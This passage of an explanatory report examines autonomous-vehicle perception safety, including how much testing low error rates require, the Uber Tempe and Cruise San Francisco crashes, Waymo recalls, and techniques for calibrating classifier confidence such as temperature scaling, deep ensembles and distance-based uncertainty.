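### How many tests would prove a low error rate?

The classifier's error rate could perhaps be much lower than 1%, but someone would have to show that it is. By the formula used earlier for cyclists, showing at 95% statistical confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* independent cases without an error. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million cases.

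Statistical confidence describes the test, not the classifier's score. It means that if the true error rate were one in a million or higher, a test of this size would reveal an error at least 95% of the time.

The example car produces three million outputs in about four hours, but successive frames of the same object are not independent cases. The last column of the next table therefore counts each object once, assuming it stays in view for ten seconds.

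| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Driving time, counting every output | Driving time, counting each object once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 173 days | 47 years |

A fleet of 100 cars could complete the 47 years of driving in six months. Checking the classifier's answers is harder, because someone has to know the correct class of every object, and people's labels for KITTI and Cityscapes were wrong far more often than once in a million. A single genuine error raises the requirement from 3 million cases to about 4.7 million. A claim about one group needs 3 million cases from that group, which means 150 million objects in total if the group makes up 2% of objects.

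The amount of detail in the test log also affects how confident an assessor can be. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor (a classifier that decides whether the car's planned manoeuvre may go ahead) and an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that it meets a very strict target. After a long run without failures, the assessor's confidence reaches the required 95%, and then the monitor fails once. If the log records only "one failure", enough further successes bring the confidence back to 95%. If it also records that the failure was a miss, the most sceptical assessor may never regain that confidence. The assessor's assumptions allow that a monitor meeting the target would practically never miss, in which case a single miss shows that this monitor doesn't meet it. Evidence that even an excellent monitor sometimes misses would remove this problem. The less detailed log therefore supports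 the more optimistic claim, even when the assessor uses it cautiously.

### Predictions at one in a hundred million

Cheng, Murray and Burdick tested how low a probability one can reliably estimate from driving data in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021). They studied predictions of other cars' movements rather than object classification, but rare events cause the same statistical problem in both.

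A planner can surround another car's expected path with a region that should contain the real path with probability 1 − δ, and then stay out of that region. If the guarantee covers each ten-second stretch of driving, a δ of 0.001 allows a violation about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that δ is below 10⁻⁷ for human drivers and argue that automated cars need a δ of at most 10⁻⁸, or one violation in about 32 years of non-stop driving. The explicit guarantees they found in the literature all used a δ of 0.001 or more.

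The test used drone recordings of German motorways and was deliberately easy. Every test path had close matches in the training data, the models knew which lane each car was heading for, and predictions had to hold for only two seconds. Even so, the common method of fitting a bell curve to the paths worked only down to a δ of about 0.01, and combining several bell curves didn't help at low δ. The region for a δ of roughly 10⁻⁷ was also so wide that it reached into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it difficult for other cars to drive alongside.

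Another method, quantile regression, assumes no particular curve and draws the region so that the right share of recorded paths falls outside it. It did much better than the bell curve for δ above 0.1 but quickly got worse as δ shrank, because hardly any recorded paths lie outside a region meant to exclude one in a million. The amount of data needed grew in proportion to 1/δ. If that trend continued to δ = 10⁻⁸, the method would need trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. This estimate extrapolates far beyond a modest dataset, but a theoretical lower bound on the data required grows at least as fast.

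Cheng and colleagues note that a system that must meet 10⁻⁸ doesn't usually need each component, such as a classifier, to meet it, because independent components can compensate for each other's failures. They think independence may be a fair assumption for sensor errors but not for predictions of human behaviour. Even for sensors, the assumption fails when fog or darkness affects several of them at once.

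### Counting crashes instead of errors

Testers can measure the safety of the whole car instead of testing the classifier. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the no-failures formula to miles driven. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

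That is the best case, because cars as safe as human drivers would still have some fatal crashes. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing for less serious events takes far less driving because they are more common. With 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the formula gives about 4 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

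At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. A target of 10⁻⁹ fatal failures per hour, or one in a billion hours, would be about 270 times stricter than the rate society accepts from human drivers.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that this calculation ignores everything engineers know before the road test. A car may have a simple safety system that doesn't depend on machine learning, such as one that stops the car, and engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues start with an assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. To be conservative, they assume that if the assessor is wrong, the cars are only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because that alternative is the hardest to rule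 out.

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which the test must multiply by 171, and that takes 476 million miles. The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock's formula requires, and one who starts lower needs more.

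The distance is now within reach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But Kalra and Paddock asked what testing could prove before the public uses the cars, and Waymo's total includes miles from its public taxi service. Their no-failures formula also requires that nobody dies and that the car's failure rate stays the same throughout. Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

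A follow-up paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), calculates how many further miles a car needs after an update. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Retraining a classifier to fix one kind of error could easily leave an assessor less than 99% sure that it introduced no others.

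### How many wrong outputs lead to a crash?

A car whose classifier makes two errors a second, as in the example at the start of this section, might still hardly ever crash. Many errors concern objects nowhere near the car's path. Others confuse classes that call for the same response, since a car should brake for whatever is in front of it, whether the label is "vehicle" or "cyclist". Many last for one frame before later frames correct them, and a car at 25 mph travels about a metre in that time.

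Human crash rates show that this reply is strong. At 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers go about 526,000 miles between crashes, or 21,000 hours at 25 mph. In that time, the example classifier produces about 150 million wrong outputs. If only one in 150 million led to a crash, the car would match human drivers even though its classifier is wrong 1% of the time. The 99% figure alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the car is unsafe.

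Nobody can call it safe from the 99% either, because the result depends on how many errors drop out at each stage between classifier and collision. These shares are invented:

| Stage | Share that remains | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | | 7,200 |
| Separate episodes, each lasting ten frames on average | 1 in 10 | 720 |
| The error changes the car's path or speed for the worse | 1 in 100 | 7.2 |
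| It lasts until the car can no longer stop in time | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0072 |
| No other sensor or safety check catches it | 1 in 100 | 0.000072 |
| The other road user can't get out of the way | 1 in 10 | 0.0000072 |

This car crashes once every 139,000 hours, or about 3.5 million miles, which is more than six times as far as human drivers go between reported crashes. If one harmful error in ten lasted too long, instead of one in 1,000, the car would crash every 35,000 miles, about 15 times as often as human drivers. The classifier's accuracy and calibration are the same in both cases.

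To make the conversion for a real car, engineers would have to measure each of these shares among the errors that remain after the previous stage. Averages from ordinary driving would not be enough. A person in dark clothes pushing a bicycle across an unlit road is in the car's path, may look equally odd in every frame, and may also be hard for a second camera to recognise. For that person, three of the shares could be close to one. Engineers would also need to know how often such situations arise, so they would again have to identify them first.

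Some of the shares are hard to measure even with complete recordings, as Salako and Muhammad explain for their safety monitor. If the monitor lets a manoeuvre go ahead, the rest of the recording usually shows whether that was right. If it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have been needless or prevented a crash. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted, so the answer depends on the simulation.

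A similar method could work for a classifier. Engineers could replay a recorded drive with the correct class in place of the wrong one and see whether the planner brakes earlier. This would show which errors change the planner's behavior, though only in situations that someone has recorded or thought to simulate. Salako and Muhammad don't attempt the full conversion. Their examples use illustrative reliability targets, which they say they did not derive from how often the vehicle as a whole may cause harm.

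## What do crashes and recalls show about confident errors?

Crash investigators can often establish which class the software assigned before a collision and what the car did next. To call the classification a high-confidence error, they would also need the confidence score, which the public documents on the best-known crashes and recalls don't include.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. It struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors picked the woman up 5.6 seconds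 before impact. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
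| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the past positions and usually treated the pedestrian as stationary. Once a class had lasted a moment, the software assumed that she was travelling along the left lane. In either case, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software gave objects in the class "other" no goal and ignored them unless they were directly in the way.

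Correctly classifying the woman as a pedestrian would not have solved the problem by itself. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned a goal to a pedestrian there either. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The situation was foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block.

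At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In effect, Uber set a high threshold for braking and relied on the operator to respond to hazards the software missed. But the operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

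After the one-second delay, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed maximum braking only when it would prevent a collision, not when it would only soften one. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as one of the contributing factors.

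The investigators' timelines list classes, paths and speeds, but no confidence scores. The changing labels may mean that the classifier was unsure, but a classifier can also switch from "vehicle, 99%" to "other, 99%" between two scans as a person's outline changes. Uber's software also gave priority to some tracking methods and to more recent observations, so a label could perhaps change without any score falling.

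The record shows that the system responded badly when its classification of the pedestrian kept changing, which is a different failure from holding one wrong class at 99% confidence. If the software had classified her as a vehicle throughout, it would have kept five seconds of positions that showed her moving sideways, and its predictions might have been better. The changes of class were also a warning sign that the software could have used, and that a steady error would not have given.

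After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, from about 88 metres away, and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes. The new version also contained other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

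### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The taxi detected the other car hitting the woman and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. It then failed to locate her because little more than her legs was in the lidar's view, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

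Cruise acknowledged that its robotaxi mistook a frontal collision with a pedestrian for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. It was trying to reach the kerb, but Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software had also failed to identify that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

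The record shows that the taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and that the taxi took a harmful action as a result. The published summaries give no probability for the side impact, and the software may not have computed one, since a fixed rule based on the impact sensors could have produced the same answer. But the taxi acted on that answer without a further check that could have stopped it, just as a car acts on a high-confidence error.

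The taxi had just hit someone it could no longer locate, so even a 99% confidence score that no one was underneath would not have justified moving. Moving risked dragging the person, whereas staying put would have blocked traffic for a while. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, the taxi should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.1%.

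The case also shows that a company's first account can be unreliable. Fortune (2024) reports that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and did not disclose that it had also dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

### Floodwater and school buses

American carmakers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns all of its driverless taxis, so when it issues a recall, it normally changes the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, without bringing them into a workshop.

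In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of how they responded to floodwater. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down, and drove on. The car treated the water as a reason for caution but not for stopping, so this probably wasn't a confident error about the water. Either perception gave the deep water too low a probability, or the planner had the wrong rule for a flooded road. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. As an interim remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

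An earlier recall follows a similar pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so the fault was in what they did next. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

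### Freeway construction zones

The June 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles involved something closer to a perception error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. In six events in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

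Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to a failure of recognition. For the Bay Area events, it gives two possible causes: the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the priorities were wrong, the classifier may still have identified the cones correctly. Waymo again left the field for the cause blank, and it didn't specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

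Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. A shared cause would explain this clustering, since every car in the fleet runs much the same software and is likely to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure. While a human driver's mistake is usually limited to that driver, each driverless car that reaches a misleading scene can repeat the error until someone intervenes.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. This last change does not help when the software classifies the road as open with high confidence.

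### Emergency scenes and the freeway ban

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) sent an open letter to all developers of driverless vehicles. The agency had recorded several cases of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It calls the inability to "detect and appropriately respond to such situations" a functional insufficiency. The car industry's safety standards use this term when no part has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. NHTSA also rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

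The letter's wording groups detection and response together. This makes sense for a regulator, since a firefighter's way is blocked whichever component failed, but nobody can then use the letter to count perception errors, let alone confident ones. The letter also names no company and gives no figures.

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports the two events behind the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone events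 had involved no injuries or collisions, but it suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the November events came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May, so the update did not eliminate the problem. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, citing Waymo's next recall filing, reports eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 events, compared with 13 in April and May, but these counts don't show whether the update reduced the error rate, because that depends on how many closed lanes Waymo's cars encountered in each period.

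The traffic break illustrates an error that a class score can't represent. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes, and that drivers who have never seen this tend to stay behind them anyway. The classifier may have correctly labelled the patrol cars "vehicle" with 99% confidence, but the car also needed to recognize that they were closing the road.

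Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other follows a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. According to the description of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This resembles the Tempe crash more than a 99% error, because the software had the right information and stopped using it when the view changed. Waymo finished updating the fleet for this fault on 6 November.

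### What would show that an error was confident?

From the outside, very different faults can look the same. Suppose a car drives into a closed lane. Its internal records could show any of the following:

| What went wrong | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Perception confidently took the lane for open | "Open, 99%" | A better score, or a check that doesn't use it |
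| Perception was unsure and the planner drove on | "Open, 70%" | A stricter threshold |
| Perception never reported the cones | No object and no score | A better detector, or another sensor |
| The planner gave priority to another hazard | "Closed, 99%", and a path through the lane | Different priorities in the planner |

Only the top row describes an error made with 99% confidence. To identify such an error, an investigator would need the scores for every class in each frame before the event, both before and after the tracking software combined them. The investigator would also need the threshold in use and the exact data the planner received. If perception never reported an object, only the discarded candidates and their scores could show whether the detector nearly found it. Engineers could recover most of this information by replaying the scene with the raw sensor data and the same software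 version.

Such data would show whether the classifier made a particular error with high confidence, but not whether it was overconfident, since even a calibrated classifier is sometimes wrong when it is 99% confident. Checking for overconfidence also requires scores from uneventful drives, which no recall filing contains.

Investigators can get detailed records on request. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor data from the Tempe crash, along with the object classes and paths the system predicted. NHTSA's recall form, however, has no field for a confidence score, and a company can submit it without stating the cause.

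### Crash rates

Driverless taxis may crash less often than human drivers do, which is the strongest evidence against reading too much into these cases. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles over the same distance. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are enough to measure injury crashes fairly well but barely enough to draw any conclusions about deaths.

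These percentages are the company's own, and they depend on which human drivers it compares its cars with. A fair comparison needs the same cities, the same kinds of road and the same definition of a crash. People leave many minor collisions unreported, so counting every collision makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison. Waymo only began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so an average over all its miles is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive through freeway construction zones.

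An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more of them on the road. A falling rate doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Raw crash counts are much less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Without the miles driven, this mostly shows that Waymo has by far the most cars there. Being involved in a crash also does not mean being at fault. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the year and a half before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something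 in only two, hitting a bent bollard in one and, after the operator had taken over, a parked car in the other. That record gave no sign that the cars could not predict the path of a woman pushing a bicycle.

A fleet can also have a low crash rate and still err often in one kind of scene. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet meets a closed freeway lane once every 100,000 miles, enters one in ten of them, and crashes in one in 100 of those it enters. In 271 million miles it would meet about 2,700 closed lanes, enter 270 and crash about three times. Human drivers would have about 515 crashes over that distance, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Three crashes more or fewer would barely change the comparison, yet the software would be wrong at one in ten closed lanes and would put construction workers at risk.

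Crash rates also measure the whole car rather than its classifier. Even if Waymo's figures are accurate, they would be as compatible with poorly calibrated confidence scores as with well-calibrated ones, because the rest of the system may usually keep the classifier's errors from causing crashes.

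## Can a model be trained or corrected to be less confident when it is wrong?

Engineers can lower a classifier's confidence by rescaling its scores, averaging several networks, or training a network to report its uncertainty in another form. To be useful, a method must lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. If it lowers both equally, the car either stops far more often or uses a lower threshold and acts on the same errors as before. The method must also run fast enough for a moving car.

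### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax step. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between the logits and so lowers the confidence. For the logits 6, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the percentages are:

| Class | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 99.1% | 88% | 60% |
| Cyclist | 0.7% | 7% | 22% |
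| Pedestrian | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

The chosen class stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The correction adds one division per class, so it takes almost no time.

Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on a calibration set, a collection of labelled images not used for training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that raising the temperature makes a classifier's output more uncertain on every input, by nearly any reasonable measure of uncertainty. It also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the chosen class. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, has 110 adjustable numbers for ten classes, while temperature scaling has one. However, it can change the chosen class, and Guo and colleagues found that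 it worked less well.

The procedure can make an overconfident classifier worse if the calibration set contains no errors, because the loss then keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, which pushes every score towards 100%. This can easily happen with a small calibration set. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of classifying all of 100 independent images correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, or smoothing the calculation slightly.

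A larger problem is that one constant applies to all images. Suppose a two-class classifier produces a logit gap of 5, which gives 99.3% confidence, both by day and at night, but its answers are right 95% of the time by day and only 70% at night. Matching confidence to accuracy requires a temperature of 1.7 for the daytime images and 5.9 for the night-time images. Engineers whose calibration set contains only daytime images will choose 1.7, and the planner will then receive a confidence of 95% at night for answers that are wrong 30% of the time. If they used 5.9 throughout, the daytime scores would also fall to 70%, and confidence would hardly ever be high enough for the car to drive on.

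With two classes, temperature scaling can't change which of two images gets the higher score. If a right answer has a gap of 5 and a wrong one a gap of 7, their scores are 99.3% and 99.9%. At *T* = 2 they become 92% and 97%, so any threshold that accepts the right answer still accepts the wrong one. With more classes the order can change a little, but not in a way that favours right answers. Temperature scaling can still make a car with a fixed braking threshold safer because fewer errors pass it, though fewer correct answers do too.

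Some researchers use a small network to set a different temperature for each image, instead of using one constant for all images. But the small network also learns from familiar images, so it may set a poor temperature for a scene unlike any of them.

### Several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting parameters. The ensemble's output is the average of the networks' percentages. Averaging helps when the networks disagree, as in this invented example:

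| Network | Vehicle | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 43% | 33.5% | 23.5% |

Network A alone would have told the planner "vehicle, 99%". The ensemble gives "vehicle, 43%", which is low enough to trigger a fallback.

In the earlier example, the annotators labelled everyone with a bicycle "cyclist". Given an image of a person pushing a bicycle, the three networks give "cyclist" 99.0%, 98.8% and 99.5%. The networks hardly disagree and their average is 99.1%, but the answer is wrong. Different starting parameters can't correct this error, because the data all three networks share doesn't distinguish people pushing bicycles from people riding them.

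When an ensemble averages its networks' outputs, three networks can reach 99% confidence in a class only if each gives it at least 97%, and ten networks only if each gives it at least 90%. A single network below that minimum therefore keeps a wrong answer under the 99% threshold, and the errors that still pass are those to which every network gives high confidence. Averaging also keeps some correct answers under the threshold, so an ensemble can be underconfident.

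Researchers often measure the disagreement with entropy, which is zero if one class has 100% and largest if all classes are equal (1.10 for three classes). In the table, the averaged percentages have an entropy of 1.07, while the individual networks' entropies average 0.59. The difference of 0.48 comes from disagreement and is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If all three networks had given 43%, 33.5% and 23.5%, the average would have been the same, but the difference would have been zero and all the uncertainty would have counted as aleatoric.

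An ensemble is a rough version of a more systematic idea. Many different parameter settings fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over parameter settings chosen before training, and uses the data to update it. Its prediction averages over all the settings, weighted by how probable they are given the data:

P(class | image, data) = ∫ P(class | image, θ) P(θ | data) dθ,

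where θ stands for the parameters. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so practical methods average over a sample of settings. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the simplest, runs the same image through one trained network several times and randomly switches off some of its units each time.

Ensembles have generally done better than these approximations. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises earlier work in which deep ensembles matched or beat approximate Bayesian networks and clearly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on out-of-distribution inputs. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) cites similar findings, including that ensembles outperformed corrections such as temperature scaling. One likely reason is that an ensemble's members are trained separately, while dropout samples are all variations of a single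 trained network.

Engineers can also apply temperature scaling to an ensemble, but *VIDS-Seg* (2026) concludes that common methods, including deep ensembles, tend to remain overconfident on unfamiliar inputs even after this correction. The study uses heart ultrasound images of children, with infants as the unfamiliar group. Temperature scaling did make the uncertainty maps of three standard methods match their errors better in both groups. The study compares these methods with a new one of its own, and ultrasound images are very different from street scenes.

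An ensemble of object detectors needs an extra step to merge the lists of boxes that its networks output. Beemelmanns and colleagues, who used ensembles and dropout as baselines, grouped boxes of the same class that belonged together, averaged each group, and removed any box that was alone in its group. If one of five networks detects a pedestrian and the others don't, the merged list contains no pedestrian. If three networks assign the same object to three different classes, the rule removes all three boxes. Disagreement that would lower a classifier's confidence can therefore cause an ensemble of detectors to miss an object.

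An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured 1.9 milliseconds per image for a single network on a data-centre graphics processor, so five in sequence should take about 10 milliseconds. Their table gives 13.2 seconds for a deep ensemble. But they also state that computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, and their ensemble took exactly five times as long to train as one network, so the 13.2 seconds probably reflect how they ran the test rather than the time an ensemble needs.

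They also timed two Bayesian approximations, which took 7 and 340 milliseconds. A car at 25 mph travels almost four metres in 340 milliseconds. The test used small single images, but a car has to process several large camera images many times a second on a less powerful computer.

### Distance from the training data

A classifier could instead become less confident as an input gets further from its training examples. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues tested this idea in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* with seven classifiers, none of them a neural network. They trained each to distinguish stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, using 200 examples of each sign, and all seven then classified 400 test signs without error.

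The researchers next tested the classifiers on five kinds of sign that were missing from the training data, such as "yield" and "roadworks ahead". Every answer was bound to be wrong, so a good classifier's confidence would have been close to 50%. LogitBoost, which combines many small decision rules into one fixed boundary between the classes, had an average uncertainty equivalent to a confidence of 99.3% to 99.9%, depending on the sign. For the informative vector machine, a faster version of a Gaussian process, the equivalent confidence was between 65% and 88%. Both classifiers had perfect scores on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed this difference.

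A Gaussian process averages the predictions of many possible functions that fit the training examples. The functions give similar predictions near the examples but diverge further away, so the average moves towards 50%. The method needs a lot of computation because it compares every training example with every other, which means 100 million comparisons for 10,000 examples. The informative vector machine reduces this computation by keeping only the most useful examples, in this case 40% of them.

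Measuring an object's distance from the training data helps only if new objects are far from that data, and Grimmett and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for an unseen class. The classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h sign, probably because it looks like the sign that prohibits lorries. Similarly, a person pushing a bicycle is likely to be close to the cyclists in the training data.

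Grimmett and colleagues also reported at first that the Gaussian-process classifiers led to much better decisions when a miss was penalized up to ten million times as heavily as a false alarm. They later withdrew that conclusion in a correction. A software setting had prevented the support vector machines, a rival type of classifier, from giving probabilities between almost zero and 0.25%, so some of their scores had dropped to almost zero. This made wrong decisions look more confident and increased their penalties. After they fixed the problem, the support vector machines did better, and one of the Gaussian-process classifiers made catastrophic decisions on a dataset of cars. The differences in uncertainty no longer led to consistently better decisions. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, avoided heavily penalized errors only by being uncertain about everything.

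The correction includes a simulation of two imaginary classifiers that are both wrong 25% of the time. One makes errors equally often at every level of confidence, and the other makes errors only when its confidence is near 50%. The second classifier never incurs a higher penalty than the first, whatever the ratio between the two types of penalty. It is therefore sound to aim for a classifier that is uncertain whenever it is wrong, although no real classifier in the study achieved this on all three datasets.

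Later deep versions measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes in its last layers, because distances between raw images mean little. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, for example, checks whether a new image's features lie near those of the training images. This works only if the network gives different things different features. A network that has learned to separate cyclists from vehicles may give a rider and a person pushing a bicycle nearly identical features, since its training doesn't require it to distinguish them.

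Some versions constrain the network so that different images can't produce nearly identical features. Manchingal and colleagues cite a finding that such constraints don't effectively improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In their timings, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty took 59 milliseconds per image. The method leaves the softmax score unchanged and reports unfamiliarity as a separate number, so it helps only if the planner uses that number. Hein and colleagues' retraining with noise images lowers the softmax score itself, but much more on noise than on realistic photographs.

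### A second network that predicts errors

Another approach is to train a separate network to recognise when the classifier is wrong. Corbière's thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) bases this on the "true class probability", the percentage that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the classifier outputs 99.1% for "vehicle" and 0.7% for "cyclist", its confidence is 99.1%. The true class probability is also 99.1% if the object is a vehicle, but only 0.7% if it is a cyclist.

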